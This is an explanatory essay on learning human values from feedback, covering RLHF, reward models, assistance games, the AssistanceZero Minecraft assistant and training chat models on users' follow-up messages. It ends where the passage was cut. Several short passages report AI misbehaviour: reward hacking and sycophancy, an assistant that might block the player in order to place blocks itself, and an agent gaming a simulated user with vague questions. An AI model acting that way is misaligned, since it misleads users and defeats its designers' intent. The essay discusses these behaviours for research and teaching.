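# Learning Human Values from Interaction and Feedback, and the Risks of Biased or Immature Signals

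## How a machine learns values from feedback

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make systems act on what people want when nobody can write down in full what that is. For example, nobody has managed to state the rules for a kind reply or a useful summary, though most people recognise one when they see it. Developers therefore record what people choose, praise, correct and abandon, and train the system to produce more of what people liked. Much of the manner of today's chatbots comes from this kind of training. Its quality depends on the quality of the feedback, which can be unreliable because people misjudge, because those who give it may differ from those the system will serve, and because some of the people giving it are still growing up.

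Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a pasta recipe. It shows her two versions, and she picks the shorter one, then writes that it should be vegan. The assistant rewrites the recipe, and she clicks the thumbs-up and closes the window without another word. A feedback signal is anything a person does or says that a system uses as evidence of what the person wants. Her wording, choice, correction, rating and silence could all be feedback signals. The choice and the rating are explicit feedback, because she was prompted to give them. The rest is implicit feedback, which people give without being asked to judge anything.

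Users rarely give explicit feedback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A language model used to classify the sentiment of their follow-up messages found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, most of it negative. Its labels matched those of human readers in three-quarters of a sample. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 chatbot conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages: rephrased requests, complaints, corrections, requests for clarification and, rarely, praise.

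Users' reactions are harder to interpret than ratings. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be pleased with code that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct answer she does not understand. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people experience AI assistants, treats a follow-up as a sign of dissatisfaction if it comes too soon for the user to have taken in the answer. Silence is even harder to interpret, since a user who leaves after getting a recipe may have gone to cook it or to look for a better one. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), in which a small language model learns from its users' reactions, does not count silence, moving on or thanks for the effort as a clear verdict.

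A user's correction can be the most informative feedback they give. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had language models repair answers that real users had found fault with, once with the user's comment and once without. The comment raised the share of successful repairs from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. These gains are rough estimates, because another model scored the repairs and its scores agreed only weakly with human judgments on these real conversations. Comments can also be hard to generalize from. The researchers' filter judged that only 48% would hold for every user who asked the same question, while the rest expressed one person's wishes. In their example, a system that treated such wishes as general lessons would suggest vegan pasta to everyone.

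### From choices to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known way to turn such signals into behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) takes OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT as the standard recipe. Developers start with a language model that can only continue a text and train it on roughly 10,000 examples until it answers questions. The model then writes competing answers to about 33,000 prompts, and people mark which answer they prefer. The developers use this preference data to train a reward model, usually a copy of the same language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer, a prediction of how people would score it. In the last step, the assistant answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model rather than a person scores each answer, and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial,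 makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Raters compare answers because recognizing the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. However, these comparisons only record relative quality, so the preferred answer may still be wrong if the other was worse.

To get from choices to numbers, developers use a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden score r and supposes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

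P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 27% when it is 1 in the other direction. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so a high score alone does not mean a good answer. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. If A scores one point higher than B, a vote for A adds 0.31 and a vote for B adds 1.31. If a hundred people compare the same two answers and 73 choose A, the total penalty is lowest when A scores about one point higher than B.

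How much the other 27 influence the assistant depends on the reinforcement learning. To limit how far the assistant changes in pursuit of reward, developers subtract a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence, which measures how far its probabilities have drifted from where they started. Lambert derives the ideal outcome of this trade-off, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and start out equally likely, and A's reward is higher by 1. At β = 1 the assistant gives A 73% of the time, matching the split among the raters. At β = 0.1 the odds in favour of A are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so the assistant almost always gives A even though about a quarter of the raters preferred B.

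The reward model is also only a stand-in for human judgement, and hard optimisation tends to exploit the places where the two differ. This leads to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the assistant fails to do what its designers wanted the reward to measure. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and repeated rare word fragments that happen to score highly. Sycophancy, telling users what they like to hear rather than what is true or good for them, is a common symptom. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic split a preference dataset in two and fitted a reward model to each half. Training against the first model's scores also raised the second model's scores until about 150,000 training samples, when the gains stopped carrying over. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned approximation.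 A larger drift penalty reduces reward hacking but slows training.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. AI systems now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make, though according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

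The idea of inferring values from behaviour is older than chatbots. Stuart Russell in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000, described inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes good behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it, instead of starting with a given reward. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of a program playing Atari video games. A reward predictor learned from their choices while the program trained on its predictions. Researchers began applying this method to language models in 2019. A related approach is the assistance game, a formal model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

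All these methods need a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's values produce the choices the machine observes, including mistaken ones. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, and do so more reliably when the difference between them is bigger. The Bradley–Terry model applies this assumption to choices between two options.

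### Faults that more data leaves in place

Noisy rationality copes well with random error. When tired raters click the wrong button, some in each direction, the tally moves towards 50–50 but the better answer stays ahead. A 55–45 split is hard to tell from chance in a hundred votes but unmistakable in ten thousand. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports an exception, an experiment in which more preference data with random labelling errors appeared to make the trained behaviour worse. The learned reward fitted the situations in the preference data but failed in those that the system reached once it trained on that reward. More data is still normally the remedy for random error, but it does not correct a signal that is biased, unrepresentative or immature.

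People give a biased signal when they err in a consistent direction. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes between paired answers from chatbots that search the web, and used a Bradley–Terry model to see which features were associated with winning. Longer answers won more often, and so did answers with more citations. It hardly mattered whether the cited page supported the claim, since the coefficient was 0.285 for citations that did and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. By the formula above, a lead of one unit on the study's normalised scale raises the predicted chance of winning from 50% to about 57% in either case. These are correlations, and the study checked whether citations supported the claims in only about 800 conversations. But if the pattern is real, collecting more votes would only measure the preference for citations more precisely, and an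 assistant trained on those votes would learn to add citations even when they are irrelevant.

A signal is unrepresentative when it comes from the wrong people or concerns the wrong options. Voters on *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that supported the claim. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that people who judged answers to scientific questions wanted fewer and more diverse citations. Both the voters and the questions differed from Search Arena's, so it is unclear which explains the contrast. Either way, a research tool for scientists built on Search Arena's votes would reflect other people's preferences about different questions.

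Even when the right people give feedback, the options they compare can mislead the learner. Raters who only see two poor answers reveal little about what a good one would look like, so Lambert wants preference data to come from the model being trained or a closely related one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises a related problem, in which the learner is wrong about which options the person had.

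A signal is immature when the person's own judgement or values are still forming, as with a child or an adolescent. A twelve-year-old might give a homework assistant a thumbs-up whenever it hands over the finished answer and a thumbs-down whenever it makes her try first. She accurately reports what she wants, and her ratings may be representative of other twelve-year-olds, but at twenty she may wish the assistant had ignored them. Adults change too. Lambert notes that preferences drift with experience, perhaps even over a long labelling session, while the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward. For a child, though, such change is a large part of growing up, and new ratings from next year's twelve-year-olds will not show where it leads.

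Votes alone cannot reveal that they are biased because, as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explains, any behaviour could come from a particular reward or from a bias in how the person pursues it. A user who picks the answer with more footnotes may value footnotes or may mistake them for accuracy, and the click is the same in both cases. A developer needs outside knowledge of the people to tell the two apart. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies mild assumptions under which the error in the learned reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so any improvement in the human model lowers the limit on how wrong the reward can be. But the human model is hard to improve from data. In the 2019 experiments, the benefit of learning people's biases with a neural network was much smaller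 than the loss from giving up an exact but slightly mistaken model of rational choice.

### What a rater is for

Whether a group of raters is unrepresentative depends on whom they were meant to represent, which developers seldom specify. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can have: extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence, and holding authority. The distinction matters when, for example, a hundred raters split 70 to 30 on whether a reply is offensive.

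Perhaps the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. If so, the company should hire people who think as its designers do, and the designers may overrule any of them. Disagreement is then noise, and if the designers side with the 30 raters in the minority, the 70 in the majority are wrong. InstructGPT worked this way: OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and when choosing raters, they used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own judgements.

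Raters can also give evidence about something the designers do not know. On a matter of fact, such as a drug dose, the company should look for raters with expertise. Agreement among them is then a good sign, and a majority verdict is defensible. With offensiveness, the fact in question is what a community thinks, so the company needs a cross-section of that community or people who can judge its views well. The 70–30 split is then the finding, and recording the reply only as "offensive" would discard it. Coyne puts Anthropic's early RLHF work in the evidence category because its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them for agreement.

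On the remaining view, the raters have authority. Like a legislature's decision, theirs counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. This requires a random and representative panel, and a company that has agreed to be bound by it. A 70–30 split here is a political disagreement, which calls for a fair procedure. Majority rule is the obvious starting point, but a minority that loses every vote has grounds for complaint, and Coyne leaves the choice of rule to further moral argument. One objection is that a company that hires the raters and writes their questions is not really under their authority. Coyne answers that governments set up independent agencies and then keep their distance. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on the company keeping its distance too, and the two clear examples Coyne offers are both research papers.

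Mixing these roles can cause problems. If a company recruits a representative panel and then drops the members who disagree with its researchers, the results reflect neither the public's judgement nor exactly the company's own. Instructions can also leave raters unsure of their role. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts that they could tell whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's. The most serious case is a company that advertises its raters' independence while keeping control, because the raters then appear responsible for the product when they are not. Coyne recommends collecting different judgements in different ways: the designers' taste for tone, knowledgeable raters for dosages, a sample of the community for offensiveness, and binding public input on whether a chatbot should take sides in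 a political controversy.

Ordinary users fit none of these roles neatly. Nobody chose the woman with the pasta recipe because she agreed with the designers, knew about cooking or belonged to a representative sample, and she did not think of closing the window as giving feedback.

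## A Minecraft assistant that infers the player's plan

In Minecraft, a video game about building with cubic blocks, a player building a house gradually reveals the plan. A row of stone on the ground shows where the walls will go, and the first few blocks of a roof suggest the rest of it. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to use this kind of implicit feedback. The assistant sees every block the player places or breaks, but never the plan itself.

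### A game with one hidden goal

The training method treats helping as an assistance game. Fern and colleagues described an early version in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the form that later work builds on. A person H and an assistant R act in the same world, and the game consists of:

- a set of states S that the world can be in;
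- two sets of actions, A^H for the person and A^R for the assistant;
- a set Θ of possible goals, one of which, θ, is the person's actual goal;
- a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which both players receive at every step;
- probabilities for the starting state and goal, and for how each pair of actions changes the state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The person knows θ and the assistant does not. The person's strategy, π_H, therefore chooses actions from the current state and the goal, while the assistant's strategy, π_R, has only the current state and the history of what both have done. Their common score is the joint return, the total discounted reward they can expect over T steps:

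J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ]

Hiding the goal changes what the assistant should do. If it knew θ, it would have nothing to learn from the player, and if she broke a block that belonged in the plan, it should put the block back. An assistant that is unsure of θ scores better by treating the broken block as evidence about the plan. Its uncertainty also makes it useful to watch her and, where the game allows, ask her questions.

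The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that started with no idea of her tastes would take the two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't account for this choice, because it assumes that people act as though nobody were watching.

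### Building without the blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues set their game in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal θ is a finished house from a collection that people built for an earlier study. They kept some of the houses back for testing. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20. At each step a player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing, which makes over 20,000 possible actions.

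The reward depends on the distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current grid into the goal. If the players' actions change the grid from s to s′, both receive d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ). Placing a correct block therefore earns both players +1, and placing a wrong one earns both −1, whoever places it.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the resulting assistant built almost nothing. With rewards of +1 for a right block and −1 for a wrong one, placing a block increases the reward on average only if the block is more likely right than wrong. An untrained assistant's blocks are nearly always wrong, so the clearest thing for it to learn early on was not to place any. Learning more than that was hard because the reward also depended on the player's own actions, and because even a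 sensible guess about a hidden plan is sometimes wrong.

Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly, as did an extra training term that encouraged correct placements. But the first change abandons the shared goal, and the researchers warn that it could teach an assistant to prevent the player from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

AssistanceZero, the algorithm they developed instead, separates predicting the person from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules of the game and who has won. In an assistance game, what happens next depends on the player, and the reward depends on a plan that the assistant cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network on the history of play to produce four outputs:

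- the probability that each cell will hold each type of block in the finished house;
- the player's likely next action;
- promising actions for the assistant;
- the total reward to expect from the current position.

To choose a move, the algorithm simulates many short futures. In each, it tries an action, draws a likely response from its predictions of the player's moves, and estimates the reward by averaging over its guesses about the house. After each batch of practice games, training brings its predictions closer to the actual houses and player moves, and its suggested actions closer to those the search selected. A version without memory of earlier moves was useless because it could not gather evidence about the plan over time.

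In this comparison, the player was a human model, a program trained to imitate people building. The researchers ran it 1,000 times on houses not used in training.

| Builders | House completed | Human model's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With the best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

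The AssistanceZero assistant did equally well when it played with only the trained network and no search, so its advantage over PPO came from better training rather than extra computing time during play.

### From simulated players to real ones

An assistant trained with a simulated player may fail with a real one, so the choice of human model matters. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models. Two were reinforcement learning programs that pursued the goal, and one of these approximated noisy rationality. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses. The recordings covered 18 sessions, and an experienced player helped in half of them. The last three models combined imitation with search.

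The goal-pursuing models built faster than people and predicted their moves badly. They finished essentially the whole house within ten minutes, while real players finished 80%. The best imitator predicted moves well but built too slowly, finishing 41% of the house in that time, apparently because its small errors accumulated. Adding search raised this to 75% with little loss of accuracy. The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the goal-pursuing models did worst, and those trained with the models that combined imitation and search did best overall.

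Sixteen people then played with the assistant. Each received a different house, practised building it alone, and then built it four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. The order varied to balance out the effect of practice, and the players did not know which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

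The players were especially impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one game it had built the walls of a house too high. The player broke a single block at the top, and the assistant removed the other extra blocks itself, without a programmed rule about walls. Walls in the houses it had trained on tended to have an even height, so one broken block was evidence about the blocks beside it.

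Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games could replace RLHF, but their study supports a narrower claim because it did not include an RLHF assistant. They did not train one, partly because raters would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The imitation-trained assistant corresponds only to the stage before RLHF. They also argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive people, because the reward depends on the true goal rather than on anyone's approval. This holds in their Minecraft game because the training program has the blueprint and can check every block against it. For a chatbot, they suggest that a second language model could judge whether the assistant had accomplished a written task, but the reward would then depend on how accurately that model judges.

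Knowing the blueprint also made the human models possible. The researchers had told each player what to build, so they could be sure that a block in the wrong place was a mistake. Outside such experiments, the learner has no record of what people wanted.

### Cake, health and self-control

Suppose a woman chooses between cake and fruit after lunch and takes the cake 8 times in 10. Under noisy rationality, these 4 to 1 odds mean that cake is worth about 1.39 more to her than fruit, since e^1.39 is about 4. But she may instead prefer fruit by 1 on the same scale because she values her health, and feel a temptation that adds 2.39 to the pull of cake. The total is still 1.39, so she would take the cake just as often. Watching more lunches would not show how much of the 1.39 comes from her values and how much from temptation. An assistant will stock the kitchen with cake if it believes the first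 account and hide the cake if it believes the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which records what she values, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and includes all her biases. A pair (p, R) fits her observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no values, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An assistant also can't avoid the risk of a large loss, because whatever it does, some reward function consistent with everything it has seen gives it at least half of the worst possible loss.

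When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and found that the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the woman values nothing and acts as she does for no reason. In another, she is perfectly rational and values exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. Any realistic account also has an opposite, in which all her values have the reverse sign and she pursues them as badly as possible. This opposite account fits her behavior equally well and takes barely more code to write down, so choosing the simplest explanation is not a way to find out which outcomes she wants and which she dreads.

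The claim that a realistic account of a person must be more complex than the absurd ones is less secure, because it is a conjecture. The two researchers support it by pointing to how detailed human biases are and how long people have failed to find a simple theory of them. The comparison also assumes a sensible programming language, because a contrived one can make any description short. But the basic result does not depend on simplicity, so the observer of the cake-eater still faces the same problem.

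### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People do distinguish one another's values from their lapses, and they often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, that they did not learn from observation alone. A machine would need some too. For example, it might assume that choices made calmly and in advance reflect a person's values better than choices made in front of the cake. If the woman leaves the cake off her shopping list every Saturday, that assumption suggests she values health more, which the list could not show by itself.

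*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) tested a similar assumption with simulated people on a grid containing donuts and kale. Each had an impulsive decision system that liked donuts and another that did not. They ate a donut whenever they started close to one, so a learner that assumed rationality inferred that they liked donuts. Learners with the correct two-system model inferred that only the impulsive system liked them. But some simulated people anticipated their own lapses, and a two-system learner that assumed they did not was as wrong about them as the learner that assumed rationality. Wrongly assuming that people anticipated their lapses did less harm, since the learner still ranked the preferences correctly.

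Learning the human model from data, rather than assuming it, still requires examples in which the person's goal is known or some other starting point, as it did in the experiments in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. How much any remaining error matters depends on its kind. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* found a reassuring limit under mild assumptions, but it also constructed tiny adversarial biases, chosen to do as much damage as possible, that make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. The Minecraft cross-tests are more encouraging about ordinary errors, since most assistants still saved work for human models they had not trained with.

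A more basic objection is that there may be no reward function to find. Assistance games allow for uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that they still assume the person has one. A Minecraft player with a blueprint clearly does, but the woman at lunch may have no settled ranking of cake and fruit.

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, propose that home assistants should at least distinguish a person whose choices really vary from one they have not observed enough. If the assistant has not observed enough, another question or a few more days of watching may help. If the person's choices really vary, it could stop looking for a single favourite, alternate between acceptable options, or pick whichever is easiest to undo. They report no experiments, and their proposal does not separate values from temptation, because a weak-willed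 person and a changeable one can produce the same record of choices.

### When to ask

An assistant can also ask someone whether she wants cake, and recent assistants try to judge when a question is worth the interruption. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that combines what a person says with what she does. If she asks for a quick Italian dinner and puts pasta in the pot, several dishes remain possible, and the robot may ask whether she wants red or white sauce. It asks when its uncertainty about the dish exceeds a penalty for interrupting her, which is highest just after a question and falls with time. In cooking tasks, most of them simulated, the robot made fewer mistakes than versions that used only her words or only her actions.

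*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the assistance game to language models. With its method, REVOIR, the assistant lists possible readings of a request, simulates the answers a user might give to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in answering. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, a right result is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and answering a question subtracts 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong result, which also subtracts 0.1, acting at once is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the assistant should act without asking.

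In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of those preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections when users could correct its answers. Language models left to reason for themselves asked very few questions, and more reasoning effort generally made them ask even fewer.

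The users in these experiments were also language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a model of the user that differed from the one simulating her, which makes the test harder, but they have not yet tried the method with people. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) shows how training with a simulated user can go wrong. Its simulated user was so cooperative that it answered vague questions, such as whether there was anything else to add, by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. During training, the agent soon asked little else. This earned a high reward but failed in more complex tasks, where the agent had to ask about precise requirements.

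Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even when the assistant asks a well-chosen question, because the answer is also behaviour. They cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. If the woman says that she values her health, the assistant still has to assume that what she says is a better guide to her values than what she eats. That is often sensible, but it is one of the normative assumptions that observation cannot provide.

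### Actions as messages and refusals as evidence

People who know an assistant is watching may act partly to inform it, like the woman making one paperclip and one staple. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows what an assistant can miss by ignoring this. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape and puts her block at the side.

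A robot that reads her action literally assumes that she is simply building. Someone who wanted the first shape would always place her block at the side, and someone who wanted the second would do so half the time. When she places her block at the side, the probability that the robot gives to the first shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, it rises only to one third, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, with the same result. Whenever b is below one third, nothing she does can get her the shape she wants.

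A pragmatic robot considers why she chose this action over the alternative. Someone who wanted the second shape would do better to put her block on top, because the robot would then almost certainly add the one at the side. A block at the side therefore suggests that she wants the first shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of her goal after one move, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person. But the advantage of sending the signal can be tiny, and then only an extremely rational person would send it reliably.

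Pragmatic reading also has a drawback when people are not sending signals. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proved that a robot that reads literally, paired with a person who teaches, does better than a robot that expects teaching, paired with a person who simply acts. In the block example, suppose that 20% of people want the first shape and nobody is signalling. The literal robot fails those 20%. The pragmatic robot serves them well, but it misreads the half of the other 80% who put their block at the side for no particular reason, so it fails 40% of people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic reading gives people more control over the outcome, even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. In their example, that is true for anyone who knows how the robot will interpret a move, but a new user may not know this.

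Refusals are ambiguous in a different way. A programmer may reject a large rewrite of her code because it is bad or because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the chance that a user accepts a proposal as

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)]))

Here ΔV is how much the proposal would improve things by the user's own standards, d is how far it departs from the current version, g(d) is how hard a change of that size is to evaluate, ρ is how much that difficulty puts her off, and κ is how decisively she responds. If κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, ΔV = d and g(d) = d², she accepts 62% of changes of size 1, 50% of size 2 and 18% of size 3, even though the largest would help her most. An assistant that ignored the difficulty of evaluating changes would conclude that she dislikes large improvements.

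The assistant can separate value from difficulty here by making proposals of different sizes, but only because the formula specifies how difficulty grows with size. The proposals that reveal the most about a user's limits are ones she will probably reject. In this example the most informative size is about 3, since she will accept small changes and almost certainly reject huge ones whatever her limits are. Zhu and colleagues found in simulations that planning proposals with this in mind worked better than proposing whatever she was most likely to accept, at least when the difficulty of checking was the main obstacle.

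## Chat models trained on users' follow-up messages

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how vaccines work, gets six paragraphs, and replies "no, shorter please". Like the Minecraft player who broke a block at the top of a wall, she has rejected something and hinted at what she wants instead. A chatbot normally uses such a message only for the rest of the conversation, but developers can also train on it so that later users get shorter answers too.

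Users' follow-up messages often contain feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the messages, users retried an earlier request and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of user messages.

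### Rewriting the rejected answer

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their method Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). In one version, the model receives the user's request, the long answer and her complaint, and writes a shorter answer. The two answers become preference data, as though a rater had chosen the shorter one. An existing reward model scores both, and the researchers discard the pair if the shorter answer scores lower.

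They train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself. Each answer's score is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability of writing it and that of a frozen copy from before training. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the short answer and halved that of the long one. The scores are then 0.07 and −0.07, and the formula gives the short answer a 53% chance of being preferred, up from 50% at the start. Further training widens the gap between the scores.

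RLHI also uses the user's history. A language model summarises her past conversations in a persona, which might mention that she likes statistics and concrete evidence, and the persona is added to the prompt during training. The other version of RLHI needs only a persona and a request. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the best and worst form a preference pair. This makes use of requests the user didn't react to, but the preference is then predicted from her history.

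The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, they replaced its answers in the logs with Llama's. So when a user asked for something shorter, she was complaining about ChatGPT's answer, but the training pair used Llama's answer, which she never saw, as the worse one.

In the main test, OpenAI's o3 model read the histories of 100 WildChat users and judged whether each user would prefer the new model's answer or ChatGPT's original.

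| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Answers rewritten without the complaint | 46.3% |
| Answers rewritten with the complaint | 52.0% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting without the user's complaint, which added 13.8 points. Including the complaint added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of single requests with no user history, including the complaint added half a point.

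Ten people also compared 50 pairs of answers each and preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained Llama 73% and 74% of the time. These raters were not the WildChat users, and the reported comparison did not include the models trained without users' words. In a separate test, RLHI raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users in that test were simulated and pointed out mistakes that human annotators had already marked.

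RLHI depends heavily on the reward model that filters the pairs. Without filtering, the gain in the o3 test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. So RLHI learns from users mainly where a conventional reward model agrees with them.

### Rereading the answer with hindsight

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) compute how likely the model would have been to give the same answer if it had been given the user's next message. They don't use a rewrite or a reward model. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she said YES or NO only.

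Call the conversation before the answer x, the answer y and the follow-up o. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability π. The method runs the model over its old answer twice, once with x alone and once with o added to the prompt as a future message that should guide the answer. The training signal for each token y_i is

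A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

where y_<i is the part of the answer before that token. A positive A_i means that the token looks better in hindsight, and a negative one that it looks worse. With some invented probabilities, the example might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the follow-up | With the follow-up | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
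| comma | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |

Training then changes the model's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + η Σ_i A_i ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here η sets the step size, and the gradient ∇_θ points in the direction that makes the token more likely. The update slightly raises the probability of YES and strongly lowers that of the comma. This makes the model more likely to stop after YES, so the next user who asks for one word is more likely to get a one-word answer.

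On average, this update has the same effect as reducing the loss

L(θ) = Σ_i KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄_θ(· | x, o, y_<i) )

The bar means that training treats the hindsight probabilities as a fixed target. Suppose that after YES the model can only write the comma or stop. The loss at that point is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.03) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.97), about 1.44. The loss reaches zero when the model, without seeing the complaint, stops 97% of the time. The method is called self-distillation because the same model, given more information, supplies the target.

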